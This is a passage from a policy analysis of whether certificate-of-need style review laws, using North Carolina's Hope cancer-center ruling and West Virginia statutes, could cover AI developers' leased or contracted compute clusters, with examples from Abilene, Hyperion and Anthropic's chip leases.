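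He then considered the types of equipment. North Carolina required a certificate to acquire a linear accelerator, an MRI scanner, a PET scanner or a simulator (a machine for planning radiation treatment), regardless of price. Hope's machines included all four types. The statute applied to acquisition by "purchase, donation, lease, transfer, or comparable arrangement". Hope argued that it would acquire nothing because it would not own the machines.

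Fitzgerald replied that Hope would put equipment into operation in North Carolina that had not been in service there. He wrote that acquiring "the ability to provide services using the Equipment" in the state was a comparable arrangement "regardless of how it is labeled or packaged". In support, he cited the legislature's stated reasons for the law, which include the burden that excess capacity places on the public as patients, health insurance subscribers and taxpayers.

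The accountant's affidavit did not help Hope with the $2 million threshold either, because the statute also counted the fair market value of equipment obtained by lease or comparable arrangement. Hope's estimate was only $53,948 below the threshold, and Fitzgerald thought it highly unlikely that the machines were worth less than that.

Another provision required a certificate for any major medical equipment that cost more than $750,000. Hope had not supplied any prices, so Fitzgerald refused to rule that its machines cost less.

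Hope also cited earlier decisions in which the agency had required no review. Fitzgerald distinguished them because the equipment in those cases either already had a certificate or had been authorized by a settlement with the state. It also did not matter that the provider was based outside North Carolina and would buy the machines outside the state, since patients would receive the service in North Carolina.

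Fitzgerald had enough facts to rule fully only on the equipment types. His capital-expenditure finding depended on an assumption about price, and he did not decide whether the machines were major medical equipment. Hope had not submitted the contract, so Fitzgerald could not examine its terms. His ruling applied only to this request and bound only the department and Hope.

Hope's failure to give prices still counted against it. A developer seeking a similar exemption might have to disclose what its provider paid for the chips, a figure the developer may not know.

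Hospitals, the state hospital association and radiology practices, including Asheville Radiology Associates, submitted the outside comments on the request, and all of them opposed it. Existing providers had a commercial reason to want a broad reading. An AI law that invited comments could give rival developers and cloud companies the same opportunity.

### The appeals

A trial court affirmed the ruling, and Hope appealed. The state Court of Appeals also ruled against Hope, in an opinion by Judge Beasley dated April 6, 2010 (*Hope-A Women's Cancer Center, P.A. v. North Carolina Department of Health*, 2010). Hope then petitioned the Supreme Court of North Carolina for review, and the court denied the petition on March 10, 2011 (*Hope-A Women's Cancer Center, Pa v. North Carolina Department of Health*, 2011). The denial left the Court of Appeals' decision in force without endorsing its reasoning.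 That decision is at page 276 of the Court of Appeals' official reports for 2010 (OpenJurist, *203 N.C. App*).

In a later case, the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings quoted the opinion on the law's "fundamental purpose", which is to limit construction to facilities that the public needs and that can operate efficiently and economically. This purpose supports Fitzgerald's reading, because a new accelerator adds the same capacity to Asheville whether the clinic buys it or pays another company to provide it. But the purpose alone does not establish how closely an arrangement must resemble a purchase or lease to count as "comparable".

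Hope also brought a separate constitutional case, *Hope-A Women's Cancer Ctr. v State, et al*. The North Carolina Judicial Branch lists its subjects as delegation of legislative authority, due process and access to the courts, so it did not concern the meaning of "acquisition".

Jay Singleton, an eye surgeon, is still challenging the law. His suit was pending in November 2025, when State Treasurer Briner and the State Employees Association asked to take part as friends of the court (Briner, 2025, *Motion to Intervene as Amici Curiae*). If Singleton wins, the Hope decisions could lose their force in North Carolina, but legislators elsewhere could still copy the law's wording.

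### What North Carolina requires now

Since 2008, legislators have raised the thresholds and removed some MRI scanners from the list, but they have kept the phrase "comparable arrangement" in all three provisions that Fitzgerald applied. The North Carolina General Assembly's definitions include the latest changes, dated November 21, 2026.

| Provision | In January 2008 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
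| Listed equipment, at any price | Linear accelerators, PET scanners, simulators, MRI scanners and others | The same, but MRI scanners only in counties with 125,000 people or fewer |
| Capital expenditure | Above $2 million | Above $4 million, adjusted yearly for medical prices |
| Major medical equipment | Above $750,000 | Above $2 million, adjusted yearly, excluding MRI scanners in counties with more than 125,000 people |

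Because Buncombe County has more than 125,000 people, Hope would no longer need a certificate for its MRI scanner, either as a listed type or as major medical equipment. It would still need one for the accelerator and the PET scanner. The definition of a capital expenditure has no exception for MRI scanners, so the MRI scanner's value would apparently still count toward the project's $4 million threshold.

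Providers still fight over the machines that remain on the list. Blythe reports in North Carolina Health News that three hospital systems competed for a certificate for a linear accelerator. The state awarded it to WakeMed, but an administrative law judge overturned the award in February 2025. WakeMed and Duke Health settled in January 2026, which left it unclear whether WakeMed would get the machine.

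Even replacing a machine can require approval. The North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services' *Denial of Exemption from Certificate of Need Review* (2020) required Onslow Radiation Oncology to obtain a certificate of need before replacing its accelerator.

### The clinic's contract and a dedicated cluster

Most of the commercial terms in Hope's contract resemble those in a cloud contract for a dedicated cluster. The right-hand column describes a common arrangement, but individual contracts vary.

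| Term | Hope's contract | Dedicated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Provider | Provider or its financing company |
| Loss, insurance and taxes | Provider | Usually the provider |
| Choice of machines | Provider chooses and may substitute, within a specification | Provider chooses within a specification and replaces failed machines |
| Staff and upkeep | Provider supplies some staff and maintenance | Provider maintains the hardware, and the developer runs the training |
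| Customer's accounts | Operating expense, according to its accountant | Operating expense if the contract is a service, though it may be a lease |
| Customer's own capital cost | $1,946,052 | Little or none |
| Other customers | None | None |
| Location | Customer's building | Provider's or landlord's building |
| New to the state | Yes | Yes, if the provider builds it for the contract |
| Equipment on a statutory list | Yes | No such list exists for AI hardware |

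Hope lost its case even though the provider would keep title and the risks of ownership. The right to substitute machines, which can matter in accounting, did not help Hope either. A developer would need to rely on the differences in the table.

A developer's cluster is usually housed in someone else's building, whereas Hope's machines would have been in its own. Fitzgerald mentioned the building, but his conclusion referred to providing services "in the State of North Carolina". On that wording, Hope would have had the same problem even if the provider had put the accelerator across the street.

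Location also matters less in computing, because a developer can run a cluster from another city, while a patient has to travel to an accelerator. The developer's best reply is that having the machines on site made them available to Hope alone. But a contract for a dedicated cluster gives one developer exclusive use wherever the machines are, so this reply works only for shared clusters.

**New equipment.** Fitzgerald stressed that Hope's machines were new to North Carolina, and he distinguished the case from earlier decisions about equipment the state had already authorized. A cluster that a provider builds for one developer is also new capacity. A developer taking over an already approved cluster is closer to the situation in those earlier decisions.

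A cluster built before the law took effect is not new to the state, but no regulator has approved it. The ruling doesn't settle how to treat such a cluster, so an AI statute would need to cover it expressly.

**Equipment types.** The strongest part of the ruling depended on a list of equipment types, which an AI law might not have. Without a list, the regulator would need to value the cluster. Fitzgerald had trouble with the two provisions that depended on value because Hope gave no prices. A list of chip models would avoid that problem and would still cover the chips after their market price fell.

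A hospital can offer radiation treatment with one accelerator, but training a frontier model takes many AI chips. A list of chips would therefore need a minimum quantity, such as 10,000 of a listed chip or an equivalent amount of computing power, and would need updating as new chips appeared.

The list would also need a rule for replacements, since operators of large clusters regularly replace failed chips. North Carolina's provision on major medical equipment exempts replacements that cost less than $3 million (adjusted yearly) if the buyer purchases them solely to replace comparable machines that it will sell or discard. A chip several times as fast as the old one might not be "comparable".

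A clinic uses its accelerator every time it treats a patient, but a developer may train a model on one cluster and serve its customers from another. The developer could then argue that it does not provide services "using" the training cluster. This technical objection could succeed if legislators copied the health-care wording without changes. They could avoid it by defining the relevant activity as training a model.

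### A broad and a narrow reading

If regulators applied it literally, Fitzgerald's sentence about "the ability to provide services" would cover many ordinary purchases that the buyer would not normally describe as acquiring equipment. A hospital that sends blood samples to an outside laboratory gains the ability to offer tests that use the laboratory's machines, and a university group that rents eight chips for a weekend gains the ability to train a small model.

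The wording of North Carolina's statute supports a narrower reading. The statute doesn't define "comparable arrangement", but courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by what the earlier items have in common. Here the earlier items are purchase, donation, lease and transfer, which normally put equipment at the recipient's disposal. On this reading, a service contract is comparable only if it does the same.

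Other states have used the phrase "comparable arrangement" in similar lists. A rule of the West Virginia Health Care Authority defines acquiring a health facility as obtaining its assets or a majority of its stock by purchase, donation, lease, stock transfer or comparable arrangement. The West Virginia Legislature's *Enr. H. B. 4230* (1990) covered spending to obtain a facility or equipment "by lease or comparable arrangement", and an older Maryland law in the Maryland State Archives used nearly the same words for plant and equipment. All three texts use the phrase alongside leasing, which weighs against applying it to every purchase of a service.

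Hope's contract meets both the narrow and the broad test because the machines would have stood in Hope's building, for Hope's use alone, until the agreement ended. A court could therefore reject Fitzgerald's broadest sentence and still rule against Hope. The case is strong authority against a customer with dedicated equipment but weak against one that shares equipment with others.

### Four ways to buy training

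The choice between the two readings affects some AI contracts more than others. The following cases assume an AI law with North Carolina's wording and a $1 billion threshold, applied to the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips at $40,000 each.

| Contract | Broad reading: ability to provide a service | Narrow reading: equipment at the customer's disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster | Covered | Covered |
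| Reserved capacity in a shared cluster | Covered | Doubtful |
| On-demand rental | Covered if read literally | Not covered |
| Finished training | Arguable | Not covered, unless the provider sets equipment aside |

A dedicated cluster is the easiest case because the developer has the whole cluster at its disposal, and the equipment is worth $4 billion. Accountants may classify the contract as a lease, and a deeming clause would then apply without any argument about whether the contract is for services. If the provider keeps enough control to make it a service contract, the developer is in much the same position as Hope.

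Reserved capacity is the most contestable case. Suppose the developer pays for the equivalent of 40,000 chips at all times, but the provider decides which machines do the work and moves jobs among them. The developer never has particular equipment at its disposal. Hope's contract didn't specify particular machines either, but any machine the provider supplied would have served Hope alone, whereas here the provider can assign the same chip to several customers in one day.

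A regulator could reply that 40 percent of the cluster is always working for one developer, and that this share is worth $1.6 billion, which exceeds the threshold. The reply is strongest if the provider bought more chips to meet the reservation, since the contract then added new capacity. If the chips were already idle, the contract only changed who used them.

An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time, and the provider can turn it away when no chips are free. The customer has reserved nothing, so it has no equipment at its disposal beyond the current hour. It also hasn't committed in advance to a large expenditure, and North Carolina's capital-expenditure provision applies to an "obligation". Exempting on-demand use would probably do little harm at the frontier, because a provider rarely has tens of thousands of connected chips idle, and a developer could lose weeks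 of work if it had to release them during a run.

A developer could also give an outside provider the data and the model's design and pay it to run the training and return a trained model. On paper, this is close to Hope's proposal for diagnostic and radiation services, but Hope planned to have the machines installed for its patients, whereas this developer would receive a finished product. If the provider uses its general cluster and manages the run itself, the developer is more like the hospital that sends out blood samples.

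Training contracts may not stay that simple, because developers often adjust a long run, for example by changing the data or restarting from an earlier point after a failure. If the developer's engineers make those decisions every day on machines the provider has set aside, the arrangement is a dedicated cluster in practice. Fitzgerald's refusal to rely on labels would then apply directly.

### Laws that name the contract

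Legislators can explicitly name contracts for purchased capacity in the law, as some rules for electric utilities do, rather than rely on "comparable arrangement" to cover them. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) describes states where a utility has a monopoly and a public commission sets its retail rates. Commissions there review a utility's plans "to build or contract for new generation". They consider whether a project serves public convenience and necessity, and they review the utility's long-term plans for meeting demand.

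A utility that contracts for power from someone else's plant may neither own the plant nor have a lease for accounting purposes. The commission still has reason to review the contract, because the utility recovers approved costs from its customers. If the utility commits to buying power for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay, just as they might if it had built the plant. Commissions therefore also ask whether a commitment was prudent, meaning reasonable given what the utility knew at the time.

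This reason for review doesn't apply to AI developers, because their customers can usually switch to a competitor and no commission sets their prices. A legislature would need another reason to review compute contracts, such as concern about what a developer could train. That concern applies equally to bought and contracted machines, and the utility rules offer a direct way to write equal treatment of the two into law.

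Idaho goes further and requires approval of the customer's contract itself. According to Glosser, House Bill 911, due to take effect in July 2026, allows a utility to serve a new load above 50 megawatts only under a contract that the state commission has approved. The commission must find that the contract does not harm other customers and that the new customer pays its full share of the infrastructure costs. A compute law could similarly require approval before a large service contract took effect.

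North Carolina's certificate-of-need law also covers one kind of supply contract. A company needs a certificate to furnish mobile medical equipment that was not in use in the state before March 18, 1993, if acquiring the equipment in the state would have required one. Hope argued that this provision did not apply to it. Fitzgerald could not tell from the request whether it did, though he thought the machines sounded fixed rather than mobile. Under such a provision, the regulator doesn't need to show that the customer acquired anything, because furnishing the equipment is enough to require a certificate.

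### A limit for ordinary purchasing

A broad rule would be unfair to small customers and expensive to administer. A customer may not know what equipment its provider uses or what that equipment cost. If the law counted the provider's whole cluster, a company that spent $10,000 on computing time could, in theory, need the same approval as one that reserved every chip.

A narrower rule would count a service contract as an acquisition only if it required the provider to set aside, for one customer, equipment worth more than the review threshold. This rule would cover the dedicated cluster and the reservation of 40,000 chips. It would exempt hourly customers, hospitals that send out laboratory tests, and developers that buy completed training runs done on a provider's general capacity. For reserved capacity, the regulator would value only the customer's share.

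The rule could also exempt equipment that a regulator had already approved. North Carolina has such an exemption for cardiac catheterization, a procedure for examining and treating the heart. A hospital there does not need a certificate to offer the procedure if the company that supplies the equipment is authorized to operate it under a certificate for mobile equipment or a settlement with the state. An AI law might limit the exemption to the uses described in the provider's application, so that approval of a general-purpose cloud would not also cover a frontier training run.

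Providers could try to avoid the rule by promising an amount of computation instead of reserving chips. Suppose a contract promised 3.5×10^26 FLOP of training within 100 days. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, the provider would need roughly 100,000 H100s. A regulator could make the same calculation from the contract, using the figures for whichever chips the provider planned to use, and treat those chips as reserved.

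A contract that promised only spare capacity would remain exempt, but the developer's run could stop whenever other customers needed the chips. Few developers would accept that risk for a frontier training run if approval took a few weeks, but more might if it took a year.

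## Whose expenditure it is when one company builds and another trains

Even if a law counts leases and dedicated clusters as capital expenditures, a developer can argue that another company spent the money and should be the one to apply. This third premise of the escape argument mostly holds under a law that places the duty only on the spender. It is much weaker under West Virginia's wording, which also covers spending "on behalf of" a regulated body. If an AI law used similar wording, Meta and Anthropic would probably have to apply for some of their largest recent projects, and OpenAI might.

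### Three ways to name the responsible party

A law can place the duty to apply on:

- whoever spends the money;
- a regulated body, such as a hospital, for any spending by it or on its behalf;
- whoever acquires equipment on a list.

The West Virginia Legislature's *Proposed health services that require a certificate of need* (2026) counts a hospital's formal decision to commit "its own funds" to a project it builds itself. It also covers a capital expenditure "incurred by or on behalf of a health care facility", and it requires a certificate for "the acquisition of major medical equipment" without specifying who acquires it.

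A review law can define the spender broadly or narrowly. North Carolina's applies to "any person", so a landlord has to apply for what it builds. A law limited to the regulated body's own funds would cover neither the landlord nor the tenant, and the cluster could go unreviewed.

The table shows who would apply under an AI law that regulates developers of frontier models, lists only AI chips, counts leases, and uses the broad version of the spender wording.

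| Who holds title | Spender wording | On-behalf wording | Acquirer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord owns the building | Landlord | Developer, if the landlord built it for the developer | Nobody, because a building is not on the list |
| A lender's special-purpose vehicle owns the chips | Vehicle | Developer, if the vehicle bought them for the developer | Vehicle when it buys, and developer when it leases |
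| A subcontractor owns the chips and rents them to the developer's cloud provider | Subcontractor | Developer, if the subcontractor bought them to fill its order | Subcontractor and provider, and developer if its contract is a comparable arrangement |

A bank that only lends money acquires no chips. It could become an acquirer later if the borrower defaulted and the bank seized the chips pledged as collateral.

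### What counts as spending on a developer's behalf

West Virginia's statute does not define "on behalf of". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only an agent, such as a contractor that spends a hospital's money as the hospital instructs. A cloud company that borrows on its own account would not be its customer's agent. On a broad reading, the phrase covers anyone who spends money so that the regulated body can use what the money buys.

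The statute's rule on gifts supports the broad reading. It treats donated property as an expenditure by or on behalf of the hospital once the gift is complete, even though the donor spends its own money and need not be anyone's agent. This support is limited because a hospital ends up owning a donated scanner, while a tenant never owns the cluster.

A developer that signs a lease in its own name has a harder time arguing that the expenditure is someone else's. West Virginia, like North Carolina, treats a valid contract to lease or finance a capital asset as a commitment to spend, so the lease would count as the developer's own commitment, whoever paid for the asset. The meaning of "on behalf of" matters most when another company signs the lease instead of the developer.

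To decide whose expenditure it is, a regulator could look at whether the developer signed before the owner committed its money, whether the owner built to the developer's specification, whether anyone else will use the cluster, and who pays if the developer leaves. An owner that builds a data center in the hope of finding a tenant is spending on its own behalf, while one that borrows against a single developer's promised rent looks much more like that developer's supplier.

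West Virginia also defines "related organization", which includes subsidiaries and joint ventures connected to a hospital through stock ownership, but its list of projects that need a certificate does not use the term. An AI law could use the term to attribute a joint venture's spending to the developer that owns part of it, but a lease alone would not make a landlord a related organization. Rules on parties acting in concert could cover some of the remaining cases.

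### Abilene: OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe

The eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. Crusoe, a data-center developer, is building it on part of Lancium's Clean Campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle leases the site and runs the buildings as part of its own cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). OpenAI uses the computing power.

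By March 2026, Crusoe had finished two of the eight buildings and expected to complete the rest by the end of the year, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The eight buildings will have a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Crusoe probably owns them, perhaps with outside investors. Oracle probably owns the chips, since it operates the site and Epoch AI lists it among the main owners of the hardware that OpenAI uses.

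Oracle appears to carry most of the risk while its lease lasts. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would presumably still owe rent to Crusoe and need to find other customers for the chips. Oracle carries more than $100 billion in debt to fund its Stargate commitments, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's exposure comes through its contracts with Oracle, under which it could pay up to $300 billion by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*, a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg. When Oracle's lease ends, the owner of the buildings takes the risk that nobody else wants them.

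### Hyperion: Meta and Blue Owl

Hyperion is Meta's data-center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the joint venture that holds it, and Meta owns 20 percent. According to *The Clocks on One Building* (Perera, 2026), the two sides agreed to fund their shares of about $27 billion in development costs, which would be $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. The money pays for the campus and its long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. Meta presumably buys the chips itself.

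Most of the money is borrowed. A holding company called Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion in bonds, mainly to the asset manager Pimco, according to TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The bonds mature in May 2049. Meta's leases start in 2029 and last four years, with renewals allowed up to a total of twenty years, so Meta could leave in 2033.

If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operations, a guarantee protects the lenders. Meta must make up the difference if the campus is worth less than a set amount, which starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. Payment also depends on other conditions in the contract. Meta therefore carries much of the residual risk on a campus it mostly does not own.

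Meta does not include the venture in its consolidated accounts. According to Perera, Meta says it cannot direct the activities that matter most to the venture's finances, which are finding and negotiating with future tenants and selling the property. TecnoAndroid reports the opposing view that Meta has effective control, because it bears the risk of construction delays and overruns and provides the guarantee.

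Meta would have trouble avoiding the duty under West Virginia's on-behalf wording, because the venture is building Hyperion for Meta and Meta signed the leases. Meta could cite its accounting position to argue that the venture spends for itself, but the accounting test concerns control over the venture's finances, including what happens after Meta leaves, rather than whom the campus is for.

The arrangement is becoming standard for Meta. In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. The venture will own the campus, and Meta will manage construction and be its "initial sole occupant". Perera puts the El Paso development costs at about $14 billion, of which $12.5 billion comes from debt.

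### Anthropic's leased chips

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much debt to the project, all of it borrowed by other companies. The total is about a hundred times what Anthropic itself spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks of Google-designed TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

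If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It must then cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors in the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and receive 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion.

Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud company, leases the buildings from them and supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf must complete the buildings, and Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years with two five-year extensions.

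Anthropic has since expanded its use of such deals. Its October 2026 filing describes five-year leases with $125.2 billion in payments before interest, according to UA.News. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion.

### Who would have to apply

| | Abilene | Hyperion | Anthropic's TPU project |
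|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Part of Lancium's campus | Joint venture | Project companies or the site developers |
| Buildings | Crusoe, probably with investors | Joint venture | Project companies |
| Chips | Oracle, probably | Meta, probably | AI XPV Platform |
| Main residual risk | Oracle, then the buildings' owner | Meta up to its guarantee, then lenders and Blue Owl's funds | Broadcom and junior lenders for chips; Google and lenders for buildings |
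| Applicant, spender wording | Crusoe and Oracle | Joint venture for the campus, Meta for chips | AI XPV Platform and the project companies |
| Applicant, on-behalf wording | OpenAI, on the broad reading | Meta | Anthropic |
| Applicant, acquirer wording | Oracle, and OpenAI if it has a comparable arrangement | Meta | AI XPV Platform and Anthropic |

OpenAI has the best argument for the third premise. It did not spend the money or sign the lease at Abilene, and Oracle can say that it bought the chips for its own cloud business. A regulator would have to rely on the broad reading of "on behalf of", or show that OpenAI's contract gives it a dedicated cluster and is therefore a comparable arrangement.

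OpenAI doesn't always use an intermediary. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. Under West Virginia's rule on contracts, that lease would count as OpenAI's own commitment.

Anthropic's dealings with TeraWulf show how little may separate the two situations. TeraWulf is the landlord and Anthropic the eventual user at both sites. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack is the tenant and supplies Anthropic. In Kentucky, Anthropic signed the $19 billion lease itself (Mullick, 2026, *Anthropic signs $19 billion AI data center lease with TeraWulf*). A law that covered only the Kentucky lease would encourage Anthropic to use an intermediary like Fluidstack next time. That is a good reason to write the broad reading into the statute.

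### A reviewed cluster with an unexamined developer

Rented compute can escape review in two ways. The cluster may go unreviewed, or a regulator may review the cluster without examining the developer or what it plans to train.

If the law covers spending by any person, all three clusters would be reviewed, because Crusoe, the Hyperion venture and AI XPV Platform would each have to apply. That may be enough for a law meant to limit total computing capacity, as certificate-of-need laws limit medical capacity.

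Information from the owner is not enough for a law about dangerous models. AI XPV Platform could describe its racks, debt and tenant, but it would have no particular reason to know how large Anthropic's next training run will be or what safety tests will precede it. Public descriptions of a site's purpose can be very general, even when the AI developer writes them. Meta says that its El Paso campus will speed up progress on AI models and support "enhancements to the core business", which could mean training, serving customers or both.

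### When the builder applies before the tenant is known

A builder that applied early could tell a regulator where the site was, how much power it would use, what it would cost and perhaps which chips it would hold. But it might be unable or unwilling to name the AI developer. Crusoe was building a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, for an unnamed tenant until it paused construction in June 2026 at the tenant's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

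Even a named tenant may not be the AI developer. In July 2026, the data-center company Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease at a Texas campus, worth $19.6 billion over its base term, with an unnamed "investment-grade customer" that turned out to be Nvidia. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026), published on September 1, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would use a data center there through Lambda, a cloud company that Nvidia has invested in. Anthropic agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion to use a site with about 350 megawatts of capacity.

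If Hut 8 had applied in July and disclosed its tenant, the regulator would have learned about the chipmaker Nvidia and might have learned nothing about Anthropic. On-behalf wording is also hard to apply here, because Hut 8 signed with Nvidia and did not clearly build for Anthropic unless the companies had already agreed on who would use the site. Lambda's purchases to equip the site for Anthropic would be a clearer case.

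Without a developer, the regulator would also have trouble judging need. It would have to forecast demand for computing in general, which even industry leaders find hard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects too much capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, while Anthropic is signing contracts that run for decades.

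Projects financed like Anthropic's are easier to review early. Lenders to a special-purpose vehicle want to know who will pay the rent, so someone has usually studied the tenant and its contract before construction starts. A regulator could require the documents used in that study with the application.

For buildings without a tenant, a law could let the regulator approve the site first but prohibit installing chips until the owner names the developer. The chips are often most of the cost. At Monarch, a campus that the London-based cloud company Nscale plans in West Virginia, they account for $47 billion of a projected $71 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*, which relays Bloomberg. A regulator that had already approved the site there would still have about two-thirds of the spending to review. The builder would risk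 putting up a building it could not fill, and its lenders would probably charge for that risk.

### When the tenant changes after approval

The same campus shows how quickly a tenant can change. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Monarch in March 2026 and dropped out during the summer. By late August, Anthropic had agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts in the first of the campus's three planned buildings. A certificate issued in the spring based on Microsoft's plans would have identified the wrong company by autumn.

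Tenants changed at Abilene too. Oracle and OpenAI had discussed adding 600 megawatts next to the existing campus, but the talks failed in March. According to ServerNews, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure the space and keep a rival's chips out, and discussed the space with Meta. Microsoft eventually took about 700 megawatts at the site.

A running cluster can also switch from one company's use to another's. Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX runs to May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. In a filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX says it is training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II and that Anthropic has access to capacity across the two Colossus sites. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use the chips for Grok without buying anything, so there would be no new expenditure to review under an outlay law.

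Some contracts name a replacement tenant in advance. Google can assume Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner if Fluidstack defaults. Google also trains frontier models, so a building approved for Anthropic's use could pass to a competitor.

West Virginia's health law has two rules that a legislature could adapt. While a certificate is in effect, a substantial change in the service it approved requires a new one. A substantial change in a facility's services also requires a certificate if it is connected with an approved capital expenditure and comes within two years of the approved activity. Adding a service that the facility did not offer in the previous 12 months counts as a substantial change.

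Applied to AI, these rules would work better for a change of purpose than for a change of tenant. Training a frontier model on a cluster approved for serving customers would count as adding a service. But if the certificate described the service only as "AI computing", Anthropic could replace Microsoft without changing the service. The certificate would have to specify the developer and the permitted use. A two-year limit would also be too short for Hyperion, because Meta cannot leave until four years after its leases start.

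The owner can change too. On August 20, 2025, Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved three gas-fired power plants that the utility Entergy planned to build for Hyperion. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, later alleged that Meta moved 80 percent of the campus into the Blue Owl venture that same day, according to Biz New Orleans' *Earthjustice Files Motion on Meta Data Center Deal*. Perera dates the financing to about October. Either way, the commission approved the plants before the new ownership was public.

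Earthjustice asked the commission to investigate, arguing that Meta could now leave after four years instead of 15 and that other customers might have to pay for the plants. Entergy replied that Meta's 15-year power agreement is irrevocable and has a parent-company guarantee. In February 2026 the commission declined to investigate, and its staff found no evidence warranting action, according to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn't warrant investigation*. Entergy may be right about the power contract, but the case shows that a regulator may decline to revisit an approval after ownership changes, so an AI law would need to state which changes reopen a review.

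Changes in size also need a rule. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July, in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, that Meta had raised its planned investment in Hyperion from $10 billion to $50 billion. North Carolina's rule on cost increases above 15 percent would require another certificate for a project that grew that much during development. If the rule applied to the spender, the applicant would be either the venture or Meta, depending on which was paying for the increase.

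### The case for a duty on the owner

Owners are relatively few, since five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Their sites are hard to hide because a large one needs land, a power supply and years of construction. More than 2,300 people were already working at El Paso when Meta announced the venture. A regulator can inspect such a site and stop the owner from switching it on, and the buildings stay in the state even if the developer using them leaves.

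Special-purpose vehicles weaken the claim about numbers. Anthropic's TPU project alone involves at least six asset-owning companies, one for the chips and one or more at each of the five sites. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also arranged for the investors Macquarie and GIC to own and fund new data centers that it will rent. Still, a vehicle that owns one set of racks and has one tenant is a convenient applicant, because the purchase, the debt and the lease are all in one company.

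The more serious objection is that the owner does not decide what the tenant trains. A regulator could make the owner collect information from the tenant, but the owner could do little to check the answers and would have a strong commercial reason to accept them. If the tenant then changed its plans, the owner might not find out.

### The case for a duty on the user

If the purpose of the law is to control dangerous training, the duty belongs with the company that does the training. Only the developer knows the planned size of a run, the model's intended abilities and the tests it will undergo. The duty would also continue to apply if the developer moved from Oracle's cluster to SB Energy's, regardless of who owned either.

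But a developer may use one cluster for several purposes. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how the company divides it between research, training and customers. A reviewer could therefore approve one building without learning much about a training run that used several. The developer would have to describe its plans for all its compute, but capital-expenditure review normally considers one project at a time.

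The companies using a data center are also harder to identify than the building itself. Cape Fear Advisors found that a CoreWeave deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings. Unless providers had to identify their customers, a regulator could miss a developer that failed to apply.

Regulators may hesitate to demand information even from a user they know. In August 2026, Louisiana's commission voted 3 to 1 against a judge's recommendation to allow subpoenas for information about Hyperion's jobs and power demand (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key data center information*). A statute could remove that discretion by listing what the developer must disclose.

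A legislature could divide the duty by what each company knows. The owner would apply before building or buying capacity, and the developer would apply before taking control of more than a set amount of it. West Virginia's on-behalf wording does not quite follow this division, because it treats the developer as responsible for the owner's spending even when the developer knows little about the construction.

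Divided review would let the regulator review a cluster again when its tenant changed, but it could leave finished clusters idle. A three-month wait would cost $3.75 billion in rent at the $1.25 billion a month in Anthropic's original SpaceX agreement, unless the parties made the contract conditional on approval, as North Carolina allows.

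## When several contracts count as one project

A developer whose leases and dedicated clusters count as capital expenditures can still try to keep each contract below the review threshold. The fourth premise of the escape argument, that this works, fails if the law has an aggregation rule that fits the deal. Such a rule adds related transactions together before comparing the total with the threshold. Mississippi's rules would probably combine five compute contracts for one training run. The District of Columbia's rule might not, because it covers several buyers who share one acquisition, and here a single developer is making several acquisitions.

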